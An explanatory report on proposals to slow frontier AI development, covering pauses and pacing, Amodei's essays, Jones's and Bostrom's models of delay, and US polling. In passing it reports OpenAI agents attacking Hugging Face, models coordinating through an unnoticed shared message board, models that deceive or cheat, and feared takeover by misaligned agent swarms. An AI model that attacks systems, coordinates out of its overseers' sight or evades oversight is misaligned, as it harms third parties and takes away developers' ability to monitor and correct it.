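# Public and political support for a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development

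## What would it mean to slow AI down, and who has proposed it?

A slowdown of frontier AI is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which companies develop the most capable AI systems. It could be anything from a wait of a few weeks between models to a worldwide ban. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, and within 72 hours the US president had called fear of AI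 a "hoax".

A deliberate slowdown is politically vulnerable because its drawbacks are immediate and visible, while its main benefit is the absence of harm, which is hard to see. Products and medicines come later, companies forgo revenue, and a lead over foreign rivals may shrink. Support can fade before the policy has had its intended effect, so how firmly people hold their view matters as much as how many hold it. It also matters which slowdown they have in mind, because the proposals differ a great deal.

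### Frontier AI and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and by extension the work of building them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier system in March 2023, but by late 2026 it was several generations old.

A company builds a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, it trains the model on vast amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips. Later training adjusts the model's behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Staff then test the model, use it inside the company and release it. A slowdown can apply at any of these stages. The choice of stage matters because a rule that covered only release would still let a company use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

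People in the field use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, divides the process into three stages. In the first, humans design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. In the second, where Parekh places the industry now, AI does most of that work while humans supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement. Parekh reserves the term for this last stage, but Amodei uses it more loosely. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry, and in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the final stage "full" recursive self-improvement. He said then that models could not yet build their successors unaided but might be able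 to "in the near future".

The worry is that if each model shortens the work on the next, progress will speed up and leave less time for testing. There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

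Superintelligence means AI that would surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Laws and polls define it differently, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing results.

### From preparing to slow down to banning

Under the mildest proposals, governments and companies would build the means to slow AI development later, without slowing it now. These include ways to verify what a rival is training and legal authority to step in. Pacing goes further by limiting how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily stops a defined activity, such as training systems above a certain size. It may last for a fixed time or until developers meet a stated exit condition. A prohibition is a ban with no end date, or one that governments would lift only when stated conditions hold.

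These categories overlap. A conditional pause with a very demanding exit condition is hard to tell from a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used the word "moratorium" in the heading of a newsletter item about a call to prohibit superintelligence. If a regulator may hold back any model that fails a safety test, pacing also amounts to a pause for a company whose model fails. The practical difference is the default, since development continues under pacing unless somebody finds a reason to hold a model back, while under a prohibition it stays stopped until somebody makes the case for going ahead.

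Some critics consider the difference between slowing and stopping decisive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier written that Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Slowing down does little for the driver unless he can see the edge before he reaches it. Amodei's case depends on the belief that researchers can now learn enough from current models to recognize the danger in advance.

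Any slowdown needs a way to define which systems it covers. The usual method is a compute threshold, a rule that applies to systems whose training took more than a stated number of computing operations. Anthropic published a framework for US regulation earlier in 2026 that set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Its rules would apply only to developers above that threshold that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A pause could instead use a compute threshold as a ceiling that no system may exceed. Compute thresholds become outdated, though. Anthropic itself expected the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, and wanted to move eventually to thresholds based on what models can do.

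### The proposals of 2023 and 2025

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signers called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and include all key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 could continue, since the signers wanted only "a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger models. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

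The letter called for a pause of at least six months but set no condition for ending it, even though its signers held that powerful systems should wait until developers are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4"; the Future of Life Institute later suggested training compute as a proxy. By the time the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the emphasis had moved to lasting rules.

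The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no fixed duration. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only on two conditions: scientists must broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Everyday AI tools fall well outside that description, and on a plain reading, frontier models that stop short of it do too. This leaves the problem of knowing beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence.

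The second condition makes public opinion part of the policy. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute objected that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent", and under the statement's wording scientists could not lift the ban on their own. But the signers did not say who would measure buy-in, what level would count as strong, or whether a poll would be enough instead of a vote. A survey might not distinguish people who had grown tired of the ban from people who had come to accept superintelligence. The requirement of scientific consensus offers some protection against this, though the statement doesn't define that either.

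### The proposals of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, was published on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduced it with 1,224 employee signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" the world could use to choose the speed of automated AI research.

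Granting that request would not stop anything, though some press coverage blurred the point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented the petition as part of a historic surge of momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", although it described the request as a framework capable of throttling development, which was close to the text. Fortune (2026) quoted the request for tools directly, Notebookcheck described tools for use "if necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said explicitly that the signers were not calling for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks this distinction let so many people sign it, because they could want the ability to slow development without agreeing that it was time to use it. The signatures are therefore good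 evidence that the signers wanted the option, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to slow down in July 2026.

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development, citing the onset of recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for safety research.

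Amodei set out three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company who check its safety practices and report incidents, as supervisors inside some banks do. The evaluators would not slow development themselves, but without them nobody could verify a promise to slow down. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so governments might have to grant limited exemptions. Amodei thought regulation of all US frontier companies would work best, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage to attack it.

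The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China, at four possible levels. The lowest is a ban on dangerous uses such as AI-assisted bioweapons, followed by mandatory safety assessments before release, then limits on AI improving itself. NDTV Profit describes the highest level as a broad restriction on the pace of development, while The New Indian Express describes it as a full pause. Amodei gave no date for the end of pacing. He instead favoured checkpoints at which a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further.

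In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation that would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the principles in detail.

1. Companies would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
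2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use where the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
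5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability levels without matching gains in safety. Amodei preferred this to caps on computing power, but proposed no specific levels.

In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei says that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states may exceed, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. The waiting period is the most concrete limit on speed in either essay, and it is far longer than the 14 days that Anthropic adopted for itself as an experiment.

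Amodei still rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But his second and fifth principles would let a regulator stop a particular model for as long as it fell short, and a waiting period that an agency could keep extending might eventually work as a conditional pause.

| Proposal | What would stop | For whom | For how long | What would end it |
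|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | The calendar; no stated test |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | The request goes to the US government | Does not arise | Does not arise |
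| Amodei, September 2026 | No general stop; limits on the rate of progress | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Open; he hopes to gain a year or two | Evidence of safety at each checkpoint |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much more capable model to improve the next; any model that fails safety requirements | Companies at or near the frontier | 60 to 90 days, extendable; for a failing model, no fixed term | The end of the wait; meeting the requirements |

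The target of these proposals has shifted over the years from the power of the systems in training, to a feared end product, to the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Somebody could reasonably favour one proposal in the table and oppose the next, and a person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down has not said which they favour.

### What counts as support

Evidence of support for a slowdown measures three different things. Agreement in a survey is the easiest to collect, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and their answers can change with the wording. Some pollsters therefore use forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two options and often state the downsides of each.

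Voting or organising for a slowdown takes more commitment than supporting one in a survey. Willingness to do either depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they choose a candidate. A large majority may want slower AI while hardly anyone changes a vote over it. Signing a petition takes more commitment than answering a survey, because signers put their names to it, but less than campaigning. Signers also choose themselves, so even a very long list of names is weak evidence of what share of the public agrees.

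Officials are the supporters who can bind a company to a slowdown, but they too can voice support without acting on it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, declared his support for "Pacing the Frontier" a week after its release, but his statement committed nobody to anything (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei's November essay by writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A bill goes further than a statement of support, but it doesn't restrict what companies may train until Congress passes it.

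## What could delay achieve, and when would it not be worth its cost?

Delay gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time and what everyone gives up while waiting. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the basic case for delay in *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the systems they build next won't be disastrous, and they fail without it. Carlsmith also thinks that AI systems could do much of this safety research themselves, so the time needed isn't fixed.

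### What people could do with the time

Most supporters of delay want the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Researchers look for cases where a model deceives or cheats, work out what in its training caused the behaviour, change the training and check whether the fault has gone. A slowdown would let them finish this work on one model before a company uses that model to build the next. Some also hope that interpretability research will let them read a model's inner workings directly. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan, and admitted that AI as a whole was ahead of the effort to understand it.

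Time also helps with testing and monitoring. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and detected this only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Slower development would give staff more chances to spot such problems before they train a stronger model, though they could still miss them.

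Outside the companies, the most urgent use of the extra time is probably security. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon. If a company holds back a model that is good at finding software flaws, software owners can fix some of those flaws before attackers get similar tools.

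Lawmakers need longer to act than AI developers do. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary on the June essay, explains Amodei's comparison of democratic institutions to Treebeard, the slow and deliberate tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. These institutions consult and write reports before they act, which is often a virtue, but AI developers see the results of their improvements within weeks. Society at large may need longer still. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions. It argues that government has to slow development because the two leading companies, with debts to pay and valuations to justify, cannot do so voluntarily.

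These uses of delay need different amounts of time. Two years could be more than enough for a set of alignment experiments, barely enough to pass a new law and far too little for a labour market to adjust. People who support the same slowdown for different reasons may therefore disagree about when it has achieved its purpose.

### Would an extra year or two greatly reduce the risk?

Amodei's claim that delay would help rests on how much he thinks researchers can learn from today's models. In September, he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

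Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research went badly before 2020 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She concluded that alignment research might not flourish while capabilities work is stopped, because the two are almost inseparable. This is a serious objection to a freeze on new models, but a weaker one to slower development, since new models would still arrive.

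It is harder to estimate how much a delay of a year or two would improve safety, and Amodei gives no figure for the risk before or after. Two of his forecasts support different answers. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. If that is roughly right, an extra year would at least double the time available to prepare, a large gain. But in his 2025 essay on interpretability he bet that the "MRI for AI" would become reliable within 5 to 10 years, and a two-year delay from late 2026 would end before even the early end of that range. For such a delay to improve safety much, either AI must greatly speed up this research or less complete measures, such as better monitoring and training, must provide most of the benefit.

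Either could happen. But the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe is a guess in both Amodei's essay and the formal models below, and his phrase "greatly reduce" is best read as an informed hope from someone who runs one of the companies concerned.

### What waiting would cost

One argument against delay is that people would die whom superintelligence might have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, some 124 million people would die during a two-year delay. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father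 died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

Slower growth would be another cost of delay. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a world in which AI raises growth from 2% a year, the rate Americans are used to, to 10%, which he chose as a very favourable assumption. Two years at 10% would make people 21% richer, compared with 4% at the usual rate.

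Supporters of a slowdown can answer that most of these benefits would come some time after a model is released. Bostrom himself expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Researchers could also keep applying existing models to medicine during a delay. So 124 million is an upper limit on the deaths that a two-year delay could cause. The true figure might be much lower, but if Bostrom and Amodei are right about what AI can do for medicine, a delay would cause some deaths.

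A pause could also slow down careful developers but not careless ones. Bostrom warns that it could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states, and that an exemption for national security could push work into the military. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. In early 2026, however, he estimated that the leader was only a few months ahead.

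Others see more room for a slowdown. Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, argued in his newsletter in September 2026 that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Amodei also thinks that coordinated pacing would preserve that lead. When Belrose argued that a pause would push work elsewhere, a commenter on her essay objected that she had assumed international arms control to be impossible. Whether rival states would join a slowdown is a separate question. The lead argument establishes that a developer or country can slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts, and that a longer slowdown requires others to take part.

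### The overhang

A pause might also create problems when it ends. If a rule stops companies from training larger models but they keep buying chips and improving their methods, they build up unused capacity, called an overhang, which they can use all at once when the rule lapses.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the supply of chips available for the largest training run quadruples and training methods become three times as efficient. Effective computing power would then grow twelvefold a year. After a two-year ban on larger training runs, a company could increase the effective computing power of its largest run 144-fold in one step, instead of releasing several intermediate models along the way. Bostrom worries that such a sudden advance would be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between. In an extreme case,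 a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

Even after the jump, however, capabilities would be roughly where they would have been on that date without a pause, so the added danger comes from skipping the intermediate steps. The overhang would probably also be smaller than in the example, because companies that cannot train bigger models have less reason to buy chips, and a pause would restrict the large experiments through which they discover many of their new methods. Regulators could also make companies resume in stages.

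The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a slowdown that freezes the largest training runs, leaves chips and research unrestricted, and then ends abruptly. Pacing should create much less overhang. But any slowdown may end abruptly if it loses political support, and development is then unlikely to resume in stages.

### Growth against extinction in Jones's models

In a 2024 paper in American Economic Review: Insights, Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

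Jones compares the two by valuing a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% yearly risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12% and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the example shows how much the decision depends on them.

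As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%.

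In his second model, society faces all the risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve their lives. But when Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. The economic case for haste is therefore weak in this model unless AI also helps people live longer.

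Putting more weight on the distant future does not settle whether delay is worth its cost either. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, since an enormous future is at stake, but it can rise above 90% if AI also halves mortality, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones's models consider only using AI or not using it. They leave out delay, the option that matters most here, although he notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to 10% of the population dying for certain. Many people think extinction is worse than that and would set stricter limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

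Other models consider what happens during a delay. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighed the danger of launching advanced AI against the dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses. He reported an error in his code in August 2025, and the corrected version showed that a pause was the best choice for some parameter values where the original had not.

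### Bostrom's optimal delay

Bostrom's paper gives the fullest formal treatment of timing. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, superintelligence lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

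The more useful model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets people delay the launch. In each year of delay, about 2.5% of them die, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The best launch date is the one that gives people the longest expected life. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
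|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady but moderate progress. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. The results are sensitive to the assumptions, however. With a 50% initial risk and 1% progress a year, the best delay is zero. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay rises to 29 years, but it falls back to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today.

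Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows. A pause at that point is valuable but short, usually lasting about four to 16 months for initial risks of 20% to 50%.

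Until then, on Bostrom's assumptions, developers should often hurry to build the system and then pause for safety work before launching it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%, people do best when developers launch it 3.7 years early, even counting the pause.

He also considers the case where nobody knows how risky the system is but developers can test it. They should then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. The crude tests he has in mind can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

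In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström, who wants development to stop, attacks Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is in an age group that stands to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's model, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. They disagree partly about the size of the risk and partly about whose interests count. Bostrom left out everyone who might be born later, and wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that if future generations count, even very long delays could be worthwhile, provided they lower the risk of extinction.

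Bostrom and Jones both find that people's interests differ. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and the poor have more to gain from abundance and less to lose, so they should accept more risk for an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. They may not hold that view, since they may see the danger differently or worry about their grandchildren. Still, a slowdown would harm these groups most, and they would have good reason to be the first to stop supporting it.

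### Slow down now, or save the option for later?

Amodei and Bostrom agree that safety research works best on systems resembling the dangerous ones, but they disagree about timing. Amodei thinks current models are already close enough for researchers to learn what they need, so he wants to begin now. Bostrom thinks the greatest gains come at the end. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises Bostrom's paper as saying that slowing down might make sense at the very end of the exponential, though it would be risky.

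There is also a political reason to wait before pausing. Bostrom writes that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Those who call for a pause also lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

Saving the slowdown for the final stage of development works only if somebody recognises that stage and is able to stop. OpenAI failed to notice the message board for months, which is a reason to doubt that developers would recognise it. Stopping may also be hard, because commercial and military pressure to continue will probably be greatest when the system is nearly ready. If AI research is largely automated by then, the period in which a pause would do most good could also be too short for a legislature to act.

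"Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools to use later, which makes sense if it is uncertain when to pause. Verification methods and legal powers take years to create, and a late pause requires them as much as an early one. Preparation also carries risks, because a government able to enforce a worldwide pause would have considerable power over other things. But the case for building these tools now is stronger than the case for using them fully now. How much to slow down in the meantime depends on how close the dangerous systems are, and better tools for stopping quickly make it safe to wait longer.

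### How durable support changes the calculation

A small example shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are invented. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10% if developers went ahead now and 8% if they took two more years over it. The chance of success rises from 90% to 92%. Suppose also that each year of delay costs a fraction c of the value of success, because people die, growth comes later or a lead shrinks. Delay breaks even when

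(1 − c)² × 0.92 = 0.90

which gives a c of about 1.1%. If a year's delay costs less than that, waiting is worthwhile.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that public support collapses, in which case society bears the full cost of the delay and the risk stays at 10%. The expected chance of success after the delay is then 91%, halfway between 90% and 92%. The break-even cost halves to about 0.55% a year.

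If the overhang from a collapsed slowdown would raise the risk to 12%, the average chance of success after the delay is (92% + 88%) ÷ 2, or 90%. This is the same as without any delay, so the slowdown would not justify even a trivial sacrifice.

Whether 1.1% is a demanding standard depends on which effects of delay a person counts. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate of about 2.5% a year before superintelligence, so the delay in the example would not be justified even with perfectly reliable support. On his assumptions, safety research would have to cut the risk from 10% to about 5.5% to justify a two-year delay. Amodei might well mean a reduction of that size when he says "greatly reduce".

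Bostrom's model uses a high death rate for a short delay. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's rate is higher because it assumes an average of 40 remaining years and spreads the risk of death evenly over time, although most people alive today face little risk of dying in the next two years. At 0.75% a year, counting only these deaths, the delay in the example is worthwhile if support is certain to last, but not if there is only an even chance that it will. For somebody who also values future generations, a year's delay loses a tiny fraction of the total value, and even a slowdown that will probably collapse may be worth trying, as long as its collapse does not increase the danger.

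The example overstates the penalty for a collapse in support. A slowdown that loses support after six months does not cause a full two years of delay, and researchers keep whatever they have learned by then. A more realistic penalty would be smaller, but not zero. With the original numbers, raising the chance of lasting support from 50% to 100% strengthens the case for delay exactly as much as doubling the risk reduction researchers achieve in those two years.

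## Does the public want AI development to slow down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most want it to slow down. In a 2025 survey for a group that campaigns on the issue, a majority also supported a pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Far fewer people think that even the most advanced systems should never be built. These polls cover only the United States, and opinion in Britain, the European Union or China may be quite different.

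In one of the most recent polls, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and 27% were content with the pace, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. NORC, which is based at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by random sampling, which usually represents the public better than a panel of volunteers.

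### Four questions that are easy to merge

Reports on AI polls often treat four different questions as one: whether AI is moving too fast, whether it should slow down, whether developers should pause, and whether governments should ban superintelligence. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70% of people under 30 thought the technology "should be slowed", but that was the share who thought AI was developing too fast. A person can believe that and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they fear losing ground to China or don't trust the officials who would enforce it.

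The table gives one result for each question. The Ipsos figure comes from Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. The last two rows come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and so had an interest in the result.

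| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% think so |
| Does AI development need to slow down? | Ipsos, March 2026 | 66% agree |
| Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 64% support it |
| Is superhuman AI something that nobody should ever develop? | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 30% think so |

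The first three figures are almost identical, but the polls can't establish that the same two-thirds of Americans want all three things, because they used different samples and ways of asking.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In polls all year, majorities have wanted AI development to slow down. A Fox News poll in January put the figure at 60% of voters. In February it was 63% of adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The highest figure, 71%, comes from a YouGov poll for The Economist conducted from 9 to 11 May.

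YouGov asked a similar question again between 29 May and 1 June, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The overall figure must therefore have been below 71%. A fall within three weeks probably reflects the change in wording or sampling error, which is a good reason not to read much into differences of a few points between pollsters.

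The close match between the Pew and AP-NORC results is also partly a coincidence. In Pew's survey, 16% of people weren't sure, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, so 75% of those who gave an opinion thought AI was advancing too quickly. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and 35% considered the pace either right or too slow, compared with 21% in Pew's survey. Some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. If so, a sizeable minority has no firm view on the speed of AI, and supporters or opponents of a slowdown could still persuade them.

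Quinnipiac University measured whether the pace of AI development surprised people, rather than whether they thought it was too fast. Its interviewers asked 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026, "Is the pace of AI development moving faster than you expected," not as fast, or about as fast? In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% chose faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Someone who had expected rapid progress could find the pace both unsurprising and far too fast, so the 51% should not be read as a lower estimate of the opinion measured in the other polls.

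### Should it slow down?

When pollsters ask directly about slowing AI development, most people favour it, but they don't want development to end. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay. *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also optimistic about what AI could do for science. These views are close to Amodei's own and suggest that a slowdown would attract more support than a halt.

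Other polls on slowing down have weaknesses in their wording. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that the development of AI needs to slow down, and 66% did. But some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, and 76% in the same poll agreed that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI. At least 42% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person could want AI to slow down because it is hard to keep up with, or could prefer a slower pace but have decided to adapt to the current one.

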